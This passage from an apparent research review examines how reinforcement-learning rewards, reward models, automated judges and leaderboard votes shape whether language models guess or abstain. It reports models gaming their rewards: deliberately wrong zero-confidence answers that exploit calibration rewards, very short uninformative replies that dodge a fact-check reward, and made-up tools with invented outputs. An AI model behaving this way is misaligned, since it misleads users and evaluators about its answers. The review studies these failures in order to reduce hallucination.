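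In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested four small open models before and after reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right or wrong, and every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models abstained 1% of the time or less after training.

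Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that had no answer, for instance because a necessary number was missing. "I don't know" earned the point on these problems but still earned nothing on the rest, the same as an error. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, abstained on only 4% of the unanswerable problems and needed a larger share of them in training before it learned to abstain.

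So a developer can restore abstention without penalizing errors, by including training questions on which abstaining is correct. But such questions mainly teach a model to spot defects in a question, not gaps in its own knowledge. The same Qwen model also abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning the limits of its knowledge. However, they tested no answerable questions outside mathematics, so a model that had started to decline nearly every factual question would have done just as well.

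### Invented tools, and a complication

A model can also make up an action. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that required a particular tool, such as a clock, but withheld the tool. The right reply was to say that the tool wasn't available. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more likely to invent the tool and its output, even when they trained only on the math problems in GSM8K.

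Ravikumar blames the GSM8K reward, arguing that the habit of always producing a number carries over to requests a model should decline. But another experiment by Yin and colleagues complicates that explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice on tool-use tasks, with the same data and reward. In one run the model called tools directly, and in the other it had to write out its reasoning first.

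| Model | Invents a tool when none is available | Misuses an irrelevant tool or invents one | Score on the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Most of the increase came with the reasoning step, although the reward was identical. Yin and colleagues conclude that the problem is associated more with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the reasoning model also learned the trained task much better, so the reward may have changed its behavior more. But a comparison without additional training points the same way. Switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B raised its failures with an irrelevant tool from 36.2% to 56.8%, while inventions with no tool available rose only from 4.1%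 to 5.4%. A right-or-wrong reward probably contributes to unwarranted answers, but long reasoning may also lead a model to them.

### What changes when errors cost more than abstentions

*TruthRL* is the cleanest test of the reward because Wei and colleagues changed nothing else. They trained the same models with two rewards. One treated errors and abstentions alike, and the other gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They trained on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, with the abstention rates calculated as the remainder.

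| Setting | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| From memory | Right-or-wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| From memory | Error penalty of 1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With retrieved documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With retrieved documents | Right-or-wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With retrieved documents | Error penalty of 1 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

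When the model answered from memory, the right-or-wrong reward increased hallucination, as its critics say it does. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but the error rate rose by 10.2 and the model stopped abstaining. When the model could consult documents, the same reward reduced the error rate because the model learned to find more of the answers. A right-or-wrong reward can therefore reduce hallucination on questions a model can learn to answer and increase it on questions it can't.

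The penalty led to far fewer wrong answers than the right-or-wrong reward in both settings. When the model answered from memory, the penalty lowered the share of wrong answers by 42.8 points and the share of correct ones by 5.7 points. On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost none of the methods could answer, the model trained with the penalty abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

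Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. On CRAG, with documents available, raising it from −0.5 to 0 to +0.5 lowered the error rate from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and accuracy from about 58% to 57% to 51%. They call zero the best choice, based on a score that also gives abstentions zero. Someone who cared more about avoiding errors could reasonably prefer +0.5.

Mohamadi and colleagues found that frontier models ignored penalties for wrong answers when the penalties were stated in prompts, but that adding a penalty during training had a strong effect. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got less than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones.

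They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on harder problems from MATH. A penalty of 1 cut the error rate from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by only about one point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut the error rate to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and accuracy fell to about 63%. By subtraction, about three quarters of the withheld answers would have been right. Withholding them is correct under that penalty, which requires 91% confidence to answer, but many students checking their homework would rather have them.

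Mohamadi and colleagues had less success training a single model to adapt to different penalties. They varied the penalty between 0 and 10 during training and stated it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points across models trained separately at each penalty. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the values used, did slightly better overall. Like Moon's threshold trials, this suggests that it is easier to train a model to be more cautious than to train it to adjust its caution to a stated number. That is a problem for open rubrics, which assume that models can adjust, but it matters less for ordinary users, who mostly need a sensible default.

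These experiments don't quite establish such a default, because the prompts for the puzzles still gave the model explicit permission to abstain.

### An abstention worth as much as a correct answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, kept a two-valued reward but based it on whether a reply contradicts documents retrieved from the web. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward is 1 if nothing in the reply contradicts the documents and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer.

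Under this reward alone, a model could get the maximum reward by always abstaining. A second term in the training objective prevents this by penalizing the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Because the original model usually answers, the easiest way to increase the reward is to keep the correct answers and replace the doubtful ones with abstentions.

After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA's questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, and its error rate over all questions fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. Training did not reduce its accuracy when it had to answer every question, which was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after.

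The training made the model much more selective, but about 60% of the answers it chose to give about obscure subjects were still wrong. If each error lost one point, it would score about −9 points per hundred questions, far better than the −51 before training but worse than a program that always abstains. On GPQA, where it abstained on 27.5% of the questions, its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

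The PopQA and GPQA prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. A test that had the model write biographies is closer to ordinary use. The average number of factual claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The training prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, which may be why the effect carried over to longer writing. The model also kept its scores in mathematics, programming and general chat.

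### How these rewards fail

Training can go too far and make a model abstain on every question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and a varying reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
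|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The thresholds, which follow from the rewards, suggest why one model collapsed and the other didn't. Granite got 47% of the questions right before training. At a threshold of 65%, always abstaining earns far more than always answering, so a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones does best to stop answering. Qwen started at 67.5%, just above the threshold. Collapse is also hard to escape, because once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and the model stops learning. (The test sets had only about 100 questions, so small differences between rows mean little.)

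Mohamadi and colleagues saw the same collapse on their puzzles at a penalty of 20. At a penalty of 10, the model nearly collapsed too, abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training. It later abstained on only 10% of them, presumably because it had learned to recognise which puzzles it could solve.

The opposite failure occurs when a model never tries abstaining. On MATH, Granite abstained on 0.03% of the problems before training and on none after reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25. Its error rate still fell, from 54% to 34%, because it became better at mathematics. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first fine-tuning it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". It then answered 35% of the problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. They point out that this halves the original model's error rate. It is a poor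 trade-off compared with reinforcement learning alone, however, because adding the fine-tuning step avoided 8 points of errors but gave up 31 points of correct answers.

Models can also exploit a reward. When Chen and colleagues weakened the term that held the model close to its original behaviour, it learned to write very short, uninformative replies, which contained few errors because they made few claims.

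Rewarding models for their stated confidence can favour deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a model states a confidence c with each answer and receives −(1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. For a fixed answer, its average reward is highest when it states its confidence honestly. But a model with a 70% chance of being right receives −0.21 on average if it answers honestly, and 0 if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models learn to exploit such rewards on some questions in practical datasets.

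Adding one point for a correct answer closes the loophole, because the honest answer then earns 0.49 on average. Tan and colleagues also prove that averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalty scheme over many thresholds gives a reward without this flaw. If each threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the average is the corrected reward above. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by having the model write its answer first and then training only the confidence it states. This improves calibration but removes no false answers unless a program or a user acts on the confidence.

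### Whether benchmarks are the source of the reward

Some benchmark material is also used in training. GSM8K is used for both training and testing, *TruthRL* trained on CRAG, and the competition problems that Shi and colleagues used include some from Omni-MATH, one of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues surveyed. But shared questions don't show that the benchmark's scoring rule led developers to choose the same rule as a reward. Benchmarks and rewards may both use right-or-wrong scoring because a program can compare a final answer with a key quickly, cheaply and without human judgement. Chen and colleagues, for example, say that the success of binary rewards in mathematics and programming inspired theirs.

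Developers train on questions with answer keys because the answers are easy to check. A program can recognise a fixed phrase such as "I don't know" at least as easily as it can check an equation, so ease of checking doesn't explain why an abstention earns nothing. Deciding how much an abstention should be worth is harder, and the collapses show what can happen when a developer chooses badly. A developer who hasn't thought about the question will give abstentions a score of zero by default.

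Benchmarks are a more convincing explanation for why developers might keep that default after learning about its effects. In *TruthRL*, the penalty lowered average accuracy from memory by 5.7 points compared with the right-or-wrong reward, so a company that advertises accuracy would look worse even though its model was better. On MATH, though, a penalty of 1 lowered accuracy by only about one point, so the pressure isn't equally strong on every benchmark. None of these studies observed a company choosing a reward, so the role of benchmarks in that choice is an inference.

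All the teams that trained with penalties or abstention rewards did so without waiting for the main leaderboards to change. Their models were small, mostly between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and a large developer might face difficulties that don't appear at that size. But the change takes only a few lines of code and some care in choosing the penalty. A developer who wants fewer false answers can make this change under the existing benchmarks, though the model will lose some accuracy. A leaderboard that penalizes errors would turn part of that loss into a gain in score, but it would reduce hallucination this way only if developers responded by changing what they reward in training.

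## Raters, automated judges and users who favour confident answers

Only part of the reward in post-training comes from checking replies against an answer key. Most requests, including those for advice and explanations, have no answer key, so developers rely on people's comparisons of replies instead. Changing how a factual benchmark is scored doesn't change these comparisons. If the people making them favour confident replies, a model can keep learning to sound sure of things it doesn't know, even if the benchmark penalises errors heavily.

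### How a preference becomes a habit

Developers call training on such comparisons reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe its usual stages:

1. Raters compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score.
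3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies get higher scores.

The second stage typically relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning wins and losses into ratings. If replies A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

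Suppose raters compare pairs of replies to questions about strangers' birthdays. In each pair, one reply confidently gives a date and the other is "I don't know". The raters can't check the dates, and they prefer the confident reply in 65% of pairs. The formula gives 0.65 when the scores differ by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, so the reward model learns to score a confident date about 0.62 higher than "I don't know". Almost all the dates are wrong, but the comparisons don't show this.

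Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest majority preference for the confident reply into a model that gives it almost every time. The training usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the original model. If the model can give only these two replies, full optimization multiplies the original odds of the confident one by e^(0.62/β). The table shows the result for a model that starts by giving each reply half the time.

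| Weight on staying close to the original model (β) | Confident replies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

Raters reject falsehoods they recognise. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors copied from the training data, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Errors about facts that a rater doesn't know and doesn't look up are harder to catch.

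Ghafouri and colleagues question whether raters' choices always express a preference. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the results shift dramatically when "I don't know" becomes an option. In two datasets used in RLHF research, raters' inconsistency was systematic, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those were value judgements, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect choices to be more stable where one reply is clearly better. But when a rater doesn't know the fact in question, tone may be the only clear difference between two replies.

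### Measured bias against doubt

The 65% in the example is invented. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured reward models' bias towards confident answers. They took pairs of replies already labelled "chosen" and "rejected" and added a random confidence score to each reply, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two replies were identical except for this score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident version higher, even if the reply was a rejected one. When the rejected reply had the high score and the chosen reply the low one, the models rated the rejected reply higher much more often than they had without the scores.

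Few real replies end with a confidence score. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examines ordinary phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I think". The researchers gave an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project the openings of replies about capital cities, without the answers. They also counted such phrases in four public comparison datasets used to train that model, one of which was synthetic.

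| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 |
| Expresses doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 |
| Plain statement | – | – | 4.03 |

In direct comparisons, the raters chose texts that expressed doubt 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose texts that expressed certainty slightly less often than plain ones, so they showed no bias in favour of certainty. The small bias against doubt may not have been a reaction to the wording, because the paired texts differed in other ways and the doubtful ones may have been worse.

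The reward model's bias looks far stronger than the raters'. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings would mean that raters prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because a reward model normally scores whole replies, not just openings. Still, a reward model can evidently exaggerate a weak tendency in its data before reinforcement learning amplifies it further.

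More recent reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and one that led a prominent ranking. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

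The bias towards long answers has changed more. The old OpenAssistant model rewarded long answers, but several newer reward models penalize them, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers curated to remove the earlier bias. Developers can evidently change what a reward model favours when they pay attention to it, but they can also overcorrect.

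Claims that human raters favour confident answers are stronger than the evidence for them. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, writes that raters penalize replies that admit uncertainty, but supports this with examples and citations instead of a new measurement. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, bases its account of the bias on the two 2024 studies described above. The bias in reward models is well established because researchers tested it by changing only the wording. None of these studies did the same with human raters, and none tested how a plain "I don't know" fares against a confident guess.

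### Which training methods leave models overconfident

If reward models favour confidence, models should become more confident after RLHF. Leng and colleagues found this when they compared two models before and after preference training. On a test of common sense, the earlier versions gave a wide range of confidence scores, while the later ones mostly gave scores near the maximum. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, base models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and their RLHF versions did the reverse.

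*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) offers a more general explanation. Fine-tuning on example answers teaches a model to match how often each answer occurs, which favours good calibration. Reinforcement learning keeps shifting probability towards whatever earns slightly more reward, as in the β table. According to the paper's analysis, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model, has a similar effect.

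They tested this by training Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same seven tasks. The table's last column gives the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
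| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO "induce overconfidence", but in this experiment both methods slightly reduced calibration error. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the results mainly show that fine-tuning on examples can repair a problem that the other two methods leave in place. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) is consistent with this interpretation, since GRPO left a model's confidence almost unchanged and mostly close to 100%. Xie and colleagues also measured the probabilities the model assigned to short answers, not how confident a reply sounds to a reader.

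Their experiment with document lookups may help explain why models respond so weakly to stated penalties. A program fetched documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that triggered a lookup rose only from 25% to 31% for the original model, because its confidence was nearly always close to zero or one. After the model was fine-tuned on examples, the share rose from 2% to 84% over the same range. A model with confidence as extreme as the original's would also change few of its decisions about whether to answer when a benchmark raised the error penalty from 1 to 9.

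Current models differ a good deal in how confident they are. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the writers' ages and genders. In the basic test, DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%. Three short texts on one topic are weak evidence about any model's general calibration, but these results are a reason not to assume that every modern assistant is overconfident on every task.

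### Automated judges

Developers also use language models as judges, to grade benchmark answers and to choose between replies. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether a judge's verdict changes when an output contains phrases of certainty or doubt that don't affect its correctness. Most of the judges marked down outputs with either kind of phrase, but they penalised doubt more heavily.

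Judges also tend to accept wrong answers, including the long mathematical ones that Kalai and colleagues warn about. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting an incorrect answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites Chalamalasetti and Vajjala's finding that judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer.

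A judge given a reference answer can make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers checked a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. Per 1,000 answers, the judge wrongly accepted 9 of the 280 incorrect ones but wrongly rejected 108 of the 720 correct ones. Some of the rejected answers agreed with the official answer but were less specific.

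Both kinds of mistake matter more once errors lose points. If a judge accepts one wrong answer in five, an error penalty of 1 sets the break-even probability at 37.5% instead of 50%, which restores some of the reward for guessing. A strict judge can instead discourage correct answers. The legal judge rejected 15% of correct answers, so with a penalty of 9, a correct answer would score 0.85 − 9 × 0.15 = −0.5 on average, and even a model that was certain of being right would do better to abstain. With a penalty of 1, the same answer would average +0.7. A leaderboard with large penalties therefore needs a judge that rarely rejects correct answers.

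### Leaderboards decided by votes

Some leaderboards have no error penalty to adjust. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, sees replies from two models whose names are hidden until after the vote, and votes that one is better, that they tie or that both are bad. A false answer counts against a model only if the voter notices the error, and voters who already know the answer often have no reason to ask.

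Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 and found that voters valued accuracy more than any other attribute, including style. Its importance varied with the prompt and differed widely between users. Tentative wording appeared in 18% of the replies, so preference training had not eliminated it.

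This is good evidence that voters do not reward only style, but it is less clear that they reward truth. Another language model scored each reply's accuracy from the prompt and the reply alone, and judges tend to be too generous under those conditions. A convincing falsehood could therefore win both the voter's approval and a high accuracy score. The statistical model also assumes that, all else being equal, a less accurate reply is never more attractive, so the data could be used to estimate how much accuracy matters but not to test whether voters sometimes prefer a falsehood.

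Links may cause a similar problem. In simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, one model's replies became more attractive when its prompt described the user's tastes, and links accounted for 42% of the gain. Users can check a claim by opening a link, but they can also vote for a reply because it has links, without opening any of them.

The French government runs a similar site called Compar:IA. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes there. After they controlled for which model wrote each reply and for other features, an increase of one standard deviation in the use of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, compared with 8% for length and 17% for varied vocabulary. These are associations, and a longer reply may win because it is more complete.

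Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. But Zilinskas and colleagues could not show that the adjusted ranking was closer to external measures of capability, so they recommend publishing both versions. A leaderboard could adjust for confident wording in the same way. That would stop tone from deciding votes, but a confident false reply would still do well if its content seemed more useful than an honest "I don't know".

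The votes can also affect training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the value of human preference data for RLHF, and Fein and colleagues warn that reward models trained on widely used preference datasets, including Arena's, may learn to reward a familiar style. A developer who wants to rank highly on Arena and also trains on its votes has two reasons to favour what voters like, and penalizing errors on a factual benchmark changes neither.

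### What users do with expressed doubt

In experiments for *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants answered questions about obscure capital cities with help from an imaginary AI system called Marvin. The first group of 25 saw only the opening of each answer, such as "I think it's". They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty or made a plain statement, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. Training a model to drop words like "certainly" would therefore do little to make people more careful, because they also take plain statements as confident.

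Three further groups of 25 saw full answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had made a good decision. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got zero for looking the answer up. These are the payoffs of an error penalty of 1, applied to the user instead of the model. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always trusting it would have given a net score of zero.

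| Marvin's wording | Good decisions during the misleading phase | Good decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Certain about five wrong answers early on | 76% | 86% |
| Doubtful about five correct answers early on | 66% | 98% |

In the remaining group, where Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy, participants made good decisions 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on nearly every confident answer and almost no doubtful ones. Misplaced doubt did more harm than misplaced certainty at first, but participants recovered from it. The harm from misplaced certainty lasted, and participants who encountered it even began to trust some of the doubtful answers, all of which were wrong.

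This is the best evidence here that people can make good use of hedging when errors have consequences for them and become visible. The groups were small, the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to guard against carelessness, and nobody had to choose between a cautious assistant and a confident one. Raters and Arena voters, by contrast, usually judge an answer before they have acted on it.

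When people do make that choice, they may prefer the fuller answer. In *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), three raters compared original answers to 50 prompts with versions from which a filter had removed poorly supported claims. They found the original answers more useful but did not clearly trust either version more. With only three raters, this is at most a hint that people will accept some unsupported claims in exchange for completeness.

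### Whether new scoring could reach the comparisons

The most direct repair is to check the facts before raters choose. In the birthday example, suppose checkers examine a share q of the pairs and always prefer the confident answer when it is right and the abstention when it is wrong. In the other pairs, raters still pick the confident answer 65% of the time. If confident answers to a certain kind of question are right with probability p, they win a share of the pairs equal to

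0.65(1 − q) + qp.

The reward model gives answering the higher score when this is above one half. The break-even value of p works like the threshold t on a benchmark, so it can be converted into an error penalty.

| Pairs with checked facts | Answering earns more reward above | Equivalent error penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23% | 0% (always) | 0 |
| 25% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 35% | 0.54 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 |

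Checking a few pairs changes little, and checking all of them is only equivalent to a penalty of 1. A comparison records which reply won but not by how much, so a dangerous error counts the same as a trivial one. To match a stricter penalty, developers would have to give some comparisons extra weight or reward factual accuracy separately. The reward model would also have to identify the kinds of question on which confident answers tend to be wrong.

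A suitable procedure for raters already exists. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators saw a reference answer with each pair of replies and had to judge correctness first. Length, fluency and formatting counted only if the replies were otherwise tied. This is practical for questions with known answers, but an open-ended reply may contain dozens of claims to check.

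Replacing comparisons with a points scheme could lose other information. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators had to recover a known order of quality among texts. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.91 when they compared texts and 0.15 when they scored them against an expert rubric. Comparisons made with better information therefore look more promising than rubrics alone.

Developers can also correct the reward model. Leng and colleagues propose two methods. One trains it to prefer high stated confidence on replies that raters chose and low confidence on replies they rejected. The other adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning, so that stating high confidence raises the reward for replies that score above the recent average and lowers it for replies that score below. If a reply scores 1.0 without its confidence statement and the recent average is 0.6, stating 90%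 confidence raises the reward to 1.32 and stating 10% lowers it to 0.68. For a reply that scores 0.2, stating 90% lowers the reward to −0.12 and stating 10% raises it to 0.52.

Both methods treat a reply as correct if raters like it or the reward model scores it highly, so a convincing falsehood still gets a higher reward when stated confidently. In one of Leng and colleagues' experiments, the first method reduced calibration error by 6.4 percentage points on school mathematics problems. On trivia questions, however, Bani-Harouni and colleagues measured errors of 0.33 and 0.36 for the two methods, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary model.

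Fein and colleagues instead identified the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to hedging, and removed it. All five reward models then penalized hedging less. They still scored direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the correct answer, and scored hedged answers higher where they couldn't. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The same technique failed against another bias, in which reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion in 24–63% of cases even though they could otherwise identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with the reward models corrected for hedging, so the effect of this correction on hallucination is unknown.

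A reward that checks facts can also create the opposite problem by teaching a model to hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, therefore penalises excessive hedging. It allows a certain number of words such as "possibly" or "perhaps", depending on the length of the description. Each extra one reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%. The penalty applies whether or not the doubt is justified, so one that is too strong could bring back the original bias towards confident answers.

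A benchmark with a hidden penalty for errors would give developers a reason to make these repairs, since training with a reward model that favours bluffing would lower their score. The benchmark would have the least influence on long, open-ended replies, which are the hardest to fact-check. Developers who also compete for votes on Arena would have to weigh a better benchmark score against a possible loss of votes.

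## Commercial reasons to keep a model answering

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025, soon after the preprint by Kalai and colleagues appeared, that honest abstention would ruin a consumer chatbot. The argument has three steps:

1. A chatbot that answered only when it was confident enough might say "I don't know" to about 30% of queries.
2. Users accustomed to getting an answer to almost everything would leave.
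3. Estimating confidence takes extra computation, so the company would also pay more for each query.

If this is right, developers would have good reason to let their products keep guessing even if every leaderboard penalized errors. Published figures allow a rough check of the 30% and the cost. The claim about users is harder to test, because no public data link a chatbot's abstention rate to how many users it loses. Small experiments on what people prefer, like those in the previous section, don't measure whether anyone cancels a subscription.

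### How often an honest chatbot would decline

Xing presents 30% as a conservative estimate based on the preprint's analysis of uncertain facts in training data. The nearest figure in that analysis is 20%, which Kalai and colleagues use in a hypothetical example as the share of birthdays that appear only once in the training data.

Even a measured share of rare facts in the training data would not show how often a model would refuse to answer, because users' questions aren't a random sample of that data. The data may contain millions of obituaries, but few people ask a chatbot for a stranger's birthday, and many want an email rewritten or a program fixed.

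The table shows 1,000 requests to a chatbot. The mix of requests and the 2% refusal rate for common facts are invented. The 63% is GPT-5-mini's abstention rate on SimpleQA.

| Kind of request | Requests | Share declined | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, coding and other tasks | 700 | 0% | 0 |
| Common facts | 250 | 2% | 5 |
| Obscure facts | 50 | 63% | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3.7% | 37 |

The same model would decline about 630 of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. For it to decline 30% of requests in ordinary use while declining only questions about obscure facts, such questions would have to make up nearly half of all requests (30/63, or 48%). A stricter threshold would raise the share declined, but not to 30%. Even if the model declined every obscure question and 10% of the common ones, it would still answer 92.5% of requests.

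Models do make errors on ordinary questions, though. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. Since one wrong answer fails the whole question, the share of individual answers that are wrong should be smaller than the remaining 7.6%.

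Questions whose answers change over time are harder. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots. In the study, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated information one time in ten, and Claude one time in three. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. If Claude had declined exactly the questions it got wrong, its refusal rate on this topic would have been slightly above Xing's figure.

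A 30% refusal rate is believable for a difficult topic but much too high for a chatbot's traffic as a whole. Xing could still be right that users would leave, because a few refusals on questions they care about might annoy them more than the average rate suggests. Evidence for that would have to come from the companies' own records.

### What a confidence estimate costs

One way to estimate confidence is to ask the model twice and compare the answers, as in the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports that a short factual question to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off and no documents to consult, cost $0.0006 on average. A second answer would roughly double the cost.

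For a service that handles 100 million factual questions a day, second answers would therefore cost $60,000 a day, or about $22 million a year. Having the model judge whether the two answers agree might double that. This is a significant expense, especially for users who pay nothing, but it is small compared with the cost of looking things up. In the same test, a question to OpenAI's model with document search cost $0.047, almost 80 times as much as the plain call. Google's equivalent cost $0.0018, three times as much. These are customer prices, which may differ from the companies' own costs. Repeating a long answer also costs more than repeating a date.

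A model's confidence can also be estimated without sampling twice. Moon got an estimate from the probability of a single word. The models in *TruthRL* learned to abstain directly, which adds no second call, and "I don't know" is usually shorter than an invented answer. Models that reason before answering could check their confidence in the text they already generate. Kirichenko and colleagues found that doubts in that reasoning are often missing from the final answer, but fixing this calls for better training more than for more computation.

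Xing's cost argument applies best to long, open-ended replies, where a careful system might have to check dozens of claims separately. For short factual questions, cost alone seems a poor reason for a model to answer rather than abstain.

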